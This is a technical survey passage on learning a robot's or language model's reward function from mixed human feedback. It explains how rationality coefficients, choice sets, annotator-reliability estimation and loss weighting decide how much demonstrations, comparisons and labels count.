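A robot that takes language literally rules out only the reward functions that contradict the words. A pragmatic robot also draws inferences from the person's choice of those words over others. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with Alice, who tells Bob she ate some of the cookies. Her statement would be literally true even if she had eaten them all, but Bob assumes she didn't, because she would have said "all" if she had.

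For example, if there were four cookies and Alice ate at least one, the literal meaning of "some" leaves Bob with four equally likely answers, so he gives a 25% chance that she ate all four. If Bob reasons pragmatically, he assumes that Alice chose between "some" and "all" according to how well each would inform him. Had she eaten all four, he would have learned the exact number from "all" but had only a one-in-four chance of guessing it from "some", so at β = 1 she would have said "some" only 20% of the time. Had she eaten one, two or three, "some" would have been the only true option. Bob's probability that she ate them all is therefore 0.2 / (3 + 0.2), or 6%. At β = 3, it falls to 0.5%, because a higher β makes the listener infer more from what the speaker left out.

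Jeon and colleagues' choice formula leads to the same kind of reasoning because it treats a sentence as a choice among possible sentences. Sumers and colleagues assume that the speaker wants the robot to earn a high reward. They distinguish between instructions, which name an action, and descriptions, which give the value of a feature. In their simulations, instructions worked better when the robot would act only once or a few times before hearing from the speaker again. Descriptions worked better when it would act alone for longer, because they also apply to situations that haven't come up yet.

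An instruction may therefore mean only "this is the best option here", in which case a robot that takes it as a general rule will infer too much. Sumers and colleagues have the robot jointly estimate the reward function and how far ahead the speaker is thinking. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) models a speaker who wants both to prompt the right action and to describe what they like. Both approaches depend on an accurate model of the speaker. If Alice uses "some" loosely, Bob's extra inference is a mistake, and a high β makes him more confident in it.

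*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* uses Gaussian measurements for language instead. Its software scores how positive or negative each message is and identifies the features the message refers to. For example, "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16 and refers to yellow objects, while "Keep it up excellent" scores +17 and refers to whatever the robot just collected. The robot treats each score as a noisy reading of the total reward from those features and looks for the feature weights that best explain all the scores. This is inverse-variance weighting applied to several unknowns at once. In tests with human teachers, the basic version learned successfully, and a version with extra assumptions about how people communicate performed almost as well as human learners.

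### Why the choice set affects the weight

β alone doesn't determine how much a choice counts. Suppose that in the example with one correction and four comparisons, the robot assumes that the person could have pushed the arm onto any of ten other paths, each worth the same as the planned one. Turning down ten worse paths is stronger evidence than turning down one. The correction now shifts the log-odds by 4.9 instead of 3, and the probability of A rises from 73% to 95%, although every β is the same as before.

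Other additions to the choice set weaken the evidence. For example, the set could contain the two original paths and two near-copies of the corrected path, with each copy worth the same as the corrected path under both candidates. The correction then shifts the log-odds by only 2.0, because the person was partly choosing between equally good paths, and the probability of A falls to 51%.

*LESS is More* (2020) points out the same problem in predicting what people will do. If one path goes left and an equally good one goes right, the choice formula gives each a probability of 50%. If we add two more paths that are almost the same as the one on the right, the probability of going left drops to 25%, even though the person's real options have hardly changed. The paper proposes a model that accounts for how similar the paths are. Without such a model, the weight of a demonstration can depend on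 how finely the software divides up the possible paths.

Mehta and Losey's method has a related effect. It compares each correction with several generated alternatives, and they note that the number of alternatives sets the relative weight of each channel. If a robot treated ten such comparisons as independent answers, each at β = 3, a single push would shift the log-odds by 30. If it treated the push as one choice among eleven paths, the shift would be 4.9, as calculated above. The person pushes the arm only once in either case, so engineers are in effect setting a weight by hand when they choose the number of alternatives.

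If the robot assumes the wrong choice set, feedback can move its estimate away from the person's actual preferences. Freedman and colleagues simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid containing lava. In one case, the person knew only two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that the person could also have taken shorter routes with less lava, but no route worse than the chosen one. It therefore inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava. A higher β would have made it more certain of this.

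Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true choice set. The average loss was 2.06 when the robot's set lacked some of the person's real options and included a better route that the person didn't have. The worst loss was 24.7. When the robot's set included all the person's options as well as the better route, the average loss was 0.23. The median loss was zero in every group, so the averages reflect a few very bad cases. They suggest erring toward a choice set that is too large rather than too small.

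### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Palan and colleagues built DemPref, a complete system for two channels. The robot uses demonstrations to form a rough belief about the feature weights, then takes that belief as its prior and refines it by asking the person to compare trajectories. Bıyık and colleagues, whose team includes most of the same researchers, extended the method and reported the original experiments again, so the two papers' shared results count as one piece of evidence.

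After the demonstrations, the robot's belief in a set of weights w is proportional to

P(w) · exp(β_D · w · Φ)

P(w) is the belief before any feedback, Φ is the total of each feature over all the demonstrations, and β_D is the reliability of demonstrations. The robot then multiplies the belief it got from the demonstrations by the Bradley–Terry likelihood of each answer. Multiplying in the opposite order would produce the same belief, so calling the demonstrations a prior doesn't give them extra weight.

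The formula leaves out the sum over the routes the person could have shown, which can reverse the conclusion about what the person wants. Suppose a person carries the mug at 20 centimetres when every other possible route is higher. Under the full choice formula, this is evidence that the person likes the mug low. The shortened formula favours a positive weight on height, because the height in the demonstration is a positive number. The size of the problem depends on how engineers define and scale the features.

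Both teams set the reliability of demonstrations by hand. Palan and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons, with minimal tuning. Bıyık and colleagues list a β of 0.02 for demonstrations, and their formula for comparisons implies a β of 1. In both papers, the β for comparisons is 50 times the β for demonstrations. At this ratio, one comparison would cancel out 50 demonstrations in the two-candidate example. Real demonstrations can still matter because they cover many features at once and can involve much larger differences in reward. In one experiment, software supplied an ideal demonstration, and Bıyık and colleagues raised its β to 0.2 because it contained no human control errors.

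The simulations covered driving on a motorway, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a target with a robot arm. In each, a simulated person answered according to a known reward function, and the researchers measured how closely the learned weights lined up with the true ones. With one demonstration, the robot needed 10 comparisons to reach a given level of accuracy. Without the demonstration, it needed 30 for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for reaching.

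More demonstrations didn't always help. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one improved learning in the landing task and, for the first 10 comparisons, in the driving task. In the reaching task, three demonstrations did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce in this task, so the extra ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights. Even a β as low as 0.1 didn't prevent this, since each new demonstration makes the channel count for more.

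To help the robot recover from a poor demonstration, they also tested including that demonstration as an option in the first question and carrying the person's favourite option forward to each later question. In the driving task, a robot that started from a poor demonstration learned as much from 10 questions with this method as it would have from well over 25 without it. The benefit was smaller when the first demonstration was good.

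The order in which the robot uses the channels affects which questions it asks. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, under their model, collecting demonstrations first gives at least as much information as asking the questions first. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better. Jeon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let a simulated robot choose its own feedback on small grids. Demonstrations were the most useful at first, and comparisons became more useful later.

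Bıyık and colleagues' robot chooses questions whose answers it can't predict but the person can give easily. It scores each question by subtracting the person's expected uncertainty from its own. If a question offers two identical trajectories, the robot is completely unsure which one the person will pick (1 bit of uncertainty), but so is the person, and the question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits. An earlier method, which Palan and colleagues had used, gives this question the highest possible score. People found the new method's questions significantly easier in tests with 15 participants on two simulated tasks and 12 participants on a real robot. The robot uses the assumed β to predict how unsure the person will be, so β also affects which questions it asks.

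Palan and colleagues also tested DemPref with 15 people and a real robot arm. Each person trained the arm twice to reach a target while staying low and avoiding an obstacle, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because they led to similar accuracy in simulation. Participants judged that the robot trained with both channels did the task better, and they preferred that system overall (p = 0.02 for each, so a difference this large would be unlikely if the systems were equally good). They didn't find it significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question.

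Many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, and the robots trained only on demonstrations often failed to reach for the target. Some had learned to weight the obstacle so heavily that they stayed away when it was closer than in training. The comparisons seem to have prevented much of this. But the study compared two channels with one and didn't vary β, so it gives no evidence that 50 to 1 was the right ratio for these people.

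## Can the reliability of each channel be learned from data?

Both DemPref teams chose their 50-to-1 ratio by hand. Feedback contains some evidence about its own reliability, since careless people contradict themselves and one another more often. But the robot has to learn the reward function from the same feedback, so it can confuse the effects of unreliability with those of the reward function.

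### What choices reveal about β

Suppose a person compares the detour around the laptop with the direct path many times and picks the detour 95% of the time. Under the choice formula, the log-odds of picking the detour equal β times the difference in reward, so

β × difference = ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 3

The detour could be worth 1 more at a β of 3, or 30 more at a β of 0.1. More answers would give a more precise value for the product of β and the difference in reward, but would never separate the two. The same is true of any set of choices, because the choice formula depends only on β multiplied by the reward.

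Comparisons don't reveal where zero is either. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that only differences in reward affect the answers, so adding 5 to every reward doesn't change them. Neither the zero point nor the scale affects which route is best, and engineers can set both by convention, for example by scoring the worst route 0 and the best route 1. Once they do, β has a definite value, which they can estimate from data.

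A second channel lets us estimate the ratio of the two channels' β values, which doesn't depend on the convention. Suppose the same person sometimes has to push the arm onto one of these two paths, and gets it onto the detour 62% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 0.5. The difference in reward is the same in both channels, so it cancels when we divide the comparisons' log-odds of 3 by 0.5. Comparisons therefore have six times the β of pushes, whatever the detour is worth. When the channels conflict, this ratio can determine which candidate reward function comes out as most likely.

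Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, prove the same result for a group of teachers who share one reward function. If a teacher picks the worse of two options with probability P, then

ln(1/P − 1) = β × difference

A "teacher" here can be a person, a channel or an instrument. If every teacher judges the same pair, their estimates are on the same scale. If the difference in reward is also known, dividing each estimate by it gives that teacher's β.

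The calculation works only if the teacher makes some mistakes, since a teacher who never errs appears to have an infinite β. It also requires all the channels to follow the same reward function. If people attend to different qualities when they rate than when they compare, as *Peering Through Preferences* suggests, the ratio will partly reflect that difference as well as noise.

An estimated β is also useful only on the reward scale that produced it. Freedman and colleagues estimated β for three kinds of COVID-19 test, treating each test as a teacher that should prefer a healthy patient to an infected one. They obtained 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a laboratory test. If a healthy patient is worth 1 more than an infected one, these values mean the tests are right 59%, 79% and 93% of the time. But the paper's simulated vaccine trial gives a patient without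 symptoms a value of 8 and a patient with a fever 0.5. With that gap of 7.5, a β of 2.54 would mean about one mistake in 190 million comparisons.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

All of this assumes that people follow the choice formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what a robot could infer without assuming anything about how people turn goals into actions. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner covers all the person's skills, habits and biases. The robot observes only the behaviour, and several very different pairs can explain it. For example, here are four explanations for someone who steers the mug around a laptop:

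| What the person wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| To keep the laptop dry | They usually choose well |
| To make exactly these movements, for their own sake | They always choose the best action |
| To avoid making exactly these movements | They always choose the worst action |
| Nothing | They move this way whatever the goal |

Every reward function fits the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Watching the person in more kitchens wouldn't help, because the last three explanations can fit any behaviour there too. Whatever the robot does, its regret would be at least half the greatest possible under some reward function that it can't rule out.

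Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The odd explanations need little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic one also has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people's planners would have to include that difference.

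The paper supports its conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex with informal arguments. But even without that conjecture, we can't use simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner seek low reward instead of high, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer.

To get further, the robot needs assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The choice formula is one. It requires β to be at least 0, which assumes that people never favour worse options over better ones. Without that limit, the robot could reverse the signs of β and every reward and still predict the same choices. The formula lets the robot learn a reward function and the ratios between channels, but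 if people's errors are systematic, the robot may mistake them for preferences.

### Calibration on known goals

To calibrate β, engineers tell a person the reward function, collect feedback and use maximum likelihood to find the β that makes this feedback most probable. This assumes that the person will pursue a goal that someone else gives them. Suppose someone answers 20 comparisons in which the better path is always worth 1 more, and gets 15 right. The best estimate of β is ln(15/5), or about 1.1. Because the engineers know the difference in reward, they get β itself and not just a ratio.

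Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of β, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.1. If the person gets all 20 right, the estimate is infinite, so engineers need to set an upper limit or use a prior over β. A demonstration can provide more information because it contains many choices.

To test how much this helps, Ghosal and colleagues simulated people giving demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops on small grids, where the colour of each square determined its reward. For each channel, the person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four randomly chosen reward functions that the robot had access to. The robot used these 20 pieces to fit β. It then received five pieces of feedback about a hidden reward function, and inferred that function from 1,000 candidates.

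The researchers compared the robot's regret when it used the fitted β, a default β of 1 and the true β. When feedback was very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default and almost the same regret as the true β, so a rough estimate was good enough in this setting. Fitting β helped most when the default was too high, because overestimating reliability does more harm than underestimating it.

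These simulated people made the kind of random mistakes the formula describes. Ghosal and colleagues therefore also simulated people with three consistent biases, who followed the formula with a β of 1 but misjudged how good their options were. The table gives the results for demonstrations.

| Bias | How the person misjudges | Regret with fitted β, compared with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness | Gives later rewards too little weight | Lower |
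| Focus on extremes | Gives too much weight to the most intense moments | Lower |
| Optimism or pessimism | Thinks good outcomes are more or less likely than they are | About the same |

A fitted β can partly compensate for a bias if the bias makes people look equally noisy whatever they are trying to do. Short-sightedness had this effect, as the best-fitting β stayed about the same across reward functions. The best-fitting β varied more with optimism, so a β fitted on the calibration goals was less suitable for the new goal. When optimism or pessimism was extreme, no reward function in the choice formula could reproduce the person's behaviour well.

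Even when the fit is good, the robot may not find the right reward function. Some very short-sighted people had a stable β and the formula could closely reproduce their behaviour, but the robot still did worse than one with a perfect model of the bias. Many candidate reward functions explained the behaviour about equally well. Someone who looks only one step ahead may take the same steps towards several different distant goals, in which case the robot can't tell which goal they have even if it knows their β.

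Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers fitted β on four functions and tested the robot on the fifth, repeating this for each function. The fitted β worked better than the default for demonstrations, which slippery controls made difficult. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit of fitting β was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request.

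The study had seven participants and one deliberately difficult channel, so it shows that calibration can work with real mistakes, but not how much it would help with ordinary controls. People may also be more or less careful when pursuing their own goal than an assigned one. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to get someone to adopt a known goal, and they leave calibration without a known goal to future work. They suggest that a robot could fit β to ordinary feedback by averaging over all the reward functions the person might have.

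### Learning reliability from agreement

When nobody knows the right answers, we can estimate people's reliability from how often they agree. Freedman and colleagues note that in three well-known language-model projects, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If two people are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, that rate of disagreement means each is right about 75% to 87% of the time. We can't tell which of two people is more reliable from their disagreements alone, but with more people, we can check who tends to agree with the rest.

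Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an algorithm for this in 1979, and Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *LADDER*, still use a version of it as a baseline. Suppose five people judge whether each of six routes is acceptable:

| Route | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
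| 4 | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that acceptable and unacceptable routes are equally common, and that each person is equally accurate on both. The algorithm starts by treating the majority as correct. Ana, Ben and Eve agree with it on five of the six routes, so each has an estimated accuracy of 5/6, or odds of 5 to 1. Cleo and Dan agree with it on four, which gives odds of 2 to 1.

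The algorithm then judges the routes again using these odds as weights. On route 6, Ana and Ben's "no" has a weight of 5 × 5 = 25, and the "yes" from Cleo, Dan and Eve has a weight of 2 × 2 × 5 = 20. The chance that the route is acceptable is 20/45, or 44%, so Ana and Ben now narrowly outvote the other three. The algorithm then re-estimates everyone's accuracy from its new judgments of the routes, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

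| Stage | Ana and Ben's accuracy | Cleo and Dan's accuracy | Eve's accuracy | Chance that route 6 is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 83% | 67% | 83% | 44% |
| Second round | 91% | 57% | 74% | 4% |
| After many rounds | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0% |

The logarithm of a person's odds gives their weight, β, in the choice formula. For two options that differ by 1 in reward, odds of 5 to 1 correspond to a β of ln 5, or about 1.6. The columns could represent channels instead of people if each channel includes verdicts on the same routes.

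Six routes are far too few to establish that Ana and Ben are perfect, as the final numbers imply. Like Bayesian weighting, the algorithm also assumes that mistakes are independent, so if Ben had copied Ana, one person's opinion would have counted twice. This assumption is especially likely to fail when all the channels come from one person, who may bring the same misunderstanding to each. If all five people overlook a danger, the algorithm treats their agreement as evidence that they are right.

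The algorithm can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal either. If we swap every right answer for its opposite and turn each accuracy of 83% into 17%, the labels are just as probable. Starting from the majority vote steers the algorithm away from that solution, on the assumption that most people are right more often than not.

The full Dawid–Skene algorithm estimates a separate error rate for each possible true answer, which lets it correct for some biases. Suppose Eve says "yes" to 95% of acceptable routes but also to 40% of unacceptable ones. Her "yes" multiplies the odds that a route is acceptable by only 95/40, or about 2.4, while her "no" multiplies the odds that it is unacceptable by 60/5, or 12. The algorithm would therefore treat a "no" from a lenient person as strong evidence.

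### A separate reliability for each teacher

The same approach works for comparisons. Instead of a yes-or-no answer for each route, the algorithm estimates a score for each route and a number η for each person:

P(person picks i over j) = η × F(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − η) × F(sⱼ − sᵢ)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores, and F is the S-shaped function from the rating model. A person with an η of 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with an η of 0.5 answers at random, and one with an η of 0 favours the worse option. As with labels, the algorithm alternates between estimating the scores and estimating each person's η.

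η describes a different kind of mistake from β. A person with an η of 0.9 and another with a β of 0.6 will both pick the better route about 86% of the time when the scores differ by 3. When they differ by 10, the first person is right only 90% of the time, and the second is right 99.8% of the time. η suits someone who occasionally clicks the wrong button, and β suits someone who finds close decisions hard. Engineers need answers to both easy and difficult questions to tell these people apart.

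Freedman and colleagues tested their method for estimating each teacher's β on two simulated teachers with true values of 0.01 and 1. They rescaled each pair of estimates so that the larger was 1, and found a mean squared error of 0.061 over 100 simulations, which they call accurate. But the rescaling removes the error in the larger estimate, so nearly all the remaining error is probably in the smaller one. A mean squared error of 0.061 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is 25 times the smaller teacher's true β. The method could probably tell a useful teacher from a nearly random one, but it couldn't reliably recover the 100-to-1 ratio between them.

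A robot that has a β for each person can choose whom to ask, and the most reliable person isn't always the best choice. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) simulated 21 teachers with known βs from 0 to 4. A robot learned better when it chose the teacher whose answer was expected to most improve its estimate than when it always asked the teacher with the highest β.

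Freedman and colleagues explain why with an example. A system recommends conferences to a student who values applied papers at 8, benchmark papers at 5 and theory papers at 1. At one conference, 80% of papers are applied and 20% are theory, so the average value is 6.6. At the other, 20% are applied and 80% are benchmark papers, so the average is 5.6. If the student valued applied papers at only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better. The system therefore needs to know how much more the student values applied papers than benchmark papers.

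A professor with a β of 50 would prefer the applied paper practically every time whether it is worth 8 or 6, so their answers couldn't show which value is right. A professor with a β of 0.5 would prefer it 82% of the time if it is worth 8 and 62% of the time if it is worth 6. But too much noise makes the difference hard to detect. For the noisy professor in the paper's example, whose β is 0.01, the rates are 50.7% and 50.2%, and it would take tens of thousands of answers to tell them apart.

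To learn from these mistakes, the system must either already know the professor's β or estimate it together with the values, which Freedman and colleagues note makes the problem harder.

### Learning weights from a small trusted set

Engineers can also pay experts to label a small set of examples carefully, and use those labels to decide how much the remaining data should count. This assumes that the experts are right and that their examples resemble the situations the system will face.

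Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, learn a weight for every training example. They first train a reward model with equal weights and measure its errors on the trusted set. For each example, they then calculate how those errors would have changed if it had counted slightly more during training. They raise the weights of examples that would have reduced the errors, lower the weights of those that would have increased them, and repeat the process.

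The researchers used about 155,000 comparisons of chatbot answers made by users of the website Arena. Their trusted set contained 6,796 comparisons of answers about science, mathematics and coding. On separate comparisons about the same subjects, learning the weights reduced the reward model's loss from 0.663 to 0.557. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the preferred answer, and assigning 50% to each answer gives a loss of 0.693. The typical (geometric mean) probability therefore rose from about 52% to 57%, which is a clear improvement but still far from certainty.

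One experiment combined 45,000 comparisons from people with 110,000 from Gemini, Google's language model. With equal weights, adding the cheaper Gemini comparisons produced a worse reward model than using the human comparisons alone. With learned weights, the combination produced a better model than either source alone. In other tests, learned weights also removed most of the damage from comparisons that Arena suspected came from bots.

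A trusted set can be quite small. When Driss and colleagues had a limited number of trusted comparisons, using 250 to learn the weights and training on the rest always worked better than training on all of them. They argue that a set too small to learn a task from can still be large enough to show which other data is useful. They also trained a simple rule to predict an example's weight from its text, and it worked on new examples and on reward models up to 14 times larger than the one used to learn it.

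These weights measure how useful an example is as well as how accurate it is, so they aren't estimates of β. A careful judgement about poetry may get little weight if the trusted set covers only science. The same person's feedback could therefore get very different weights in different systems.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate error rates directly. Their data consists of single responses labelled good or bad, and they allow the error rates to differ from one response to the next. They note that noisy labels alone generally can't reveal such rates, so they use a small set of clean labels. A neural network predicts two numbers for each response: μ, the chance that a good response gets a "bad" label, and ν, the chance that a bad response gets a "good" label. They then replace each label (1 for good, 0 for bad) with

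(label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

For example, if μ is 0.2 and ν is 0.1, a "good" label becomes 1.29 and a "bad" label becomes −0.14. A response that is actually good gets 1.29 in 80% of cases and −0.14 in the other 20%, which averages 1. A response that is actually bad averages 0. The network adjusts μ and ν until the corrected labels match the clean labels on similar responses. The reward model then trains with the same kind of correction.

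This correction removes bias but doesn't reduce the influence of noisy labels. If μ and ν are both 0.45, the labels become 5.5 and −4.5, so the least reliable labels produce the largest numbers. Their errors average out only if there are many of them and the estimated error rates are accurate. Bayesian weighting would instead give such labels very little weight.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and adding errors to the rest. The table gives R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

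| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all responses | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best rival without clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Best rival with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Much of the gain came from estimating a separate error rate for each response. Clean labels alone don't explain the gain, since the best competing method without them did almost as well as the best one with them. The improvement also carried over to chatbots. Training one chatbot with the corrected reward model raised its safety score on HarmBench, a test of how models respond to harmful requests, from 0.665 to 0.794.

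The added errors may have been easier to correct than human errors. Pan and colleagues used another reward model's predictions to decide which labels to change, so the errors followed patterns that a network could find in the text. But a tired person's mistakes may depend on the time of day, which the text doesn't show. The method also works only with labels for single responses, and the team leaves comparisons between responses to future work.

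### When simple counting works as well

Estimating reliability doesn't always improve the result. Yin and colleagues tested several methods on a related problem, estimating a language model's accuracy in each subject from user feedback. Eighteen models answered multiple-choice questions in 20 subjects, and simulated users responded in words. Each user was an expert in three subjects. In the others, they sometimes accepted wrong answers or gave no clear verdict.

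Each method's score is 1 minus its average error, so a score of 0.8 means its estimates were off by 20 percentage points on average. The table gives the scores for GPT-5.5, one of the models.

| Method | After one session of 50 questions | With all 50 sessions combined |
|---|---|---|
| One average for all subjects | 0.800 | 0.931 |
| Counting positive feedback in each subject | 0.612 | 0.888 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.601 | 0.818 |
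| GLAD-style (also estimates how hard items are) | 0.609 | 0.909 |

After one session, the single average beat the other three methods in the table for 14 of the 18 models. Another method, in which the language model read the feedback and estimated its own accuracy in each subject, beat the single average for six models, including GPT-5.5, where it scored 0.844. Dawid–Skene and simple counting never differed by more than about 0.02. With all sessions combined, Dawid–Skene beat counting for only 3 of the 18 models, while the GLAD-style method beat it for 11.

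A session has only two or three questions per subject, which is too few to estimate both the model's accuracy and the users' reliability. The single average also has an advantage when a model is about equally good at everything, although it can't show which subjects the model is weak in. The experiment used simulated users and estimated accuracy instead of rewards, so it is indirect evidence about reward learning.

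Missing feedback lowered scores more than wrong feedback did. With all sessions combined, simple counting scored 0.852 on average across the models. Correcting every wrong label raised this to 0.886, and also filling in the missing ones raised it to 1. Even a perfect model of people's errors would therefore have closed less than a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

A robot that estimates a separate β for every person and channel has the same shortage of data. One compromise is to start each estimate at the group's average and adjust it gradually as the person answers. Suppose people in a group are right 75% of the time, and engineers give that average the weight of 10 answers. Someone who gets their first five comparisons right then has an estimated accuracy of (5 + 7.5) / 15, or 83%. If the options differ by 1 in reward, the estimated β is 1.6, whereas it would be infinite if based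 on the five answers alone.

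## How are channels mixed without a model of their errors?

Estimating reliability takes data that many projects don't have, so engineers often decide the mix themselves. They can train on one channel and then another, add up the channels' losses, turn all the feedback into comparisons, or average several reward models. (A loss measures how badly a model fits the feedback, and training tries to reduce it.) Each of these methods gives every channel a weight without estimating how often people make mistakes.

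| Recipe | What sets each channel's weight |
|---|---|
| Training in stages | The order of the channels and the length of the last stage |
| Adding losses | The coefficients or sampling rates, and the amount of data |
| Converting everything into comparisons | How many comparisons the software makes from each piece of feedback |
| Averaging reward models | How widely each model's scores spread |

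### One demonstration against 100 comparisons

Suppose a person gives 10 demonstrations and 1,000 comparisons. Engineers average the loss within each channel and add the two averages, with coefficients a and b:

total loss = a × (sum of demonstration losses) / 10 + b × (sum of comparison losses) / 1,000

If a and b are equal, each demonstration's loss is weighted by 1/10 and each comparison's by 1/1,000, so one demonstration has the weight of 100 comparisons, although nobody chose that ratio. If the engineers instead sum all 1,010 losses without averaging, the ratio is 1 to 1. The table shows some other common choices.

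| How engineers combine the losses | Comparisons that one demonstration is worth |
|---|---|
| Average within each channel, equal coefficients | 100 |
| Average within each channel, comparisons' coefficient 100 times larger | 1 |
| Sum over all items | 1 |
| Sum, with each of a demonstration's 50 steps as an item | 50 |
| Draw half of the training batches from each channel | 100 |

The last row follows from a result in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024). At each training step, the paper's algorithm picks one of two channels at random, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. On average, this is the same as adding the two losses with those probabilities as coefficients, but it needs less memory because it computes only one loss at a time.

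Averages and sums also respond differently to new data. If the person goes from 1,000 comparisons to 10,000, averaging leaves the channel's total weight unchanged and cuts the weight of each comparison to a tenth. Summing makes the channel's total weight ten times larger. Bayesian weighting works like the sum, because multiplying likelihoods adds their logarithms. *MAVRL* criticises additive losses for giving channels an influence "fixed by design choices", but its own objective, as written, averages within each channel. Taken literally, that objective would give the single demonstration in the paper's grid experiments as much weight as all 64 comparisons combined.

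Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, weight each channel by how much data it contains. They reason that with 1,000 comparisons and one demonstration, fitting the comparisons well probably matters more than fitting the demonstration. This is sensible if the items are about equally reliable. But if the comparisons are hurried clicks and the demonstration is careful, the clicks will still dominate because there are more of them.

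### How a coefficient differs from β

A coefficient multiplies the whole loss, while β multiplies the difference in reward inside it. Suppose the reward model scores the path a person chose d higher than the other path. The loss for that comparison is

w × ln(1 + exp(−d)) with a coefficient of w, or

ln(1 + exp(−β × d)) with a rationality coefficient of β.

Setting w to 3 has the same effect as recording the person's answer three times, whereas setting β to 3 assumes that the person makes fewer mistakes.

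Lowering β and scaling down the loss can lead to different conclusions. In the earlier example of a person who picked the detour in 8 of 10 comparisons, lowering β from 1 to 0.4 raised the probability of reward function A, which gives the detour a higher reward than B does, from 32% to 79%. Keeping β at 1 and multiplying the loss by a coefficient of 0.4 raises A's probability only to 43%, so B stays ahead. With only one channel, a coefficient can change how confident the robot is but not which reward function fits best.

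The two numbers also affect training differently. The table lists the slope of the loss, which measures how strongly one comparison pushes the model to increase d.

| Current value of d | Push with w = 3 | Push with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (the model favours the wrong path) | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.0004 |

A comparison with a high β has almost no further influence once the model scores the preferred option well above the other, whereas one with a high coefficient keeps widening that gap for longer, which makes the model fit the other channels' feedback less well.

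When measurements have Gaussian errors, coefficients can replace an error model, because multiplying a squared error by w has the same effect on the estimate as dividing its variance by w. In the mug example, coefficients of 1 for the careful setting and 1/9 for the hurried push give a height of 9.4 centimetres, the same as Bayesian weighting. Engineers could therefore set ideal weights for such measurements by hand, but only if they knew the size of the errors.

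### Training in stages

Brown and colleagues describe the current standard approach as training on demonstrations and then refining the result with comparisons. DemPref, the Bayesian system with a 50-to-1 ratio, also starts with demonstrations, but it carries forward a full probability distribution, which includes the uncertainty in its estimates. An ordinary neural network carries forward only its current parameters, which don't record how much evidence supports them.

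Suppose the demonstrations indicate that the mug should be 10 centimetres above the table, and the comparisons indicate 4. The first stage trains the model on the demonstrations and brings it to 10. The second stage trains it on the comparisons, and each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 4. After 5 steps the model is at 7.5 centimetres, and the demonstrations have 59% of the weight. After 50 steps it is at 4.03 centimetres, and they have 0.5%. Choosing when to stop training therefore also sets how much the demonstrations count.

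Fernando and colleagues prove, for a simplified language model, that on some datasets a gap remains between the result of staged training and the best compromise between the two losses, however long both stages run.

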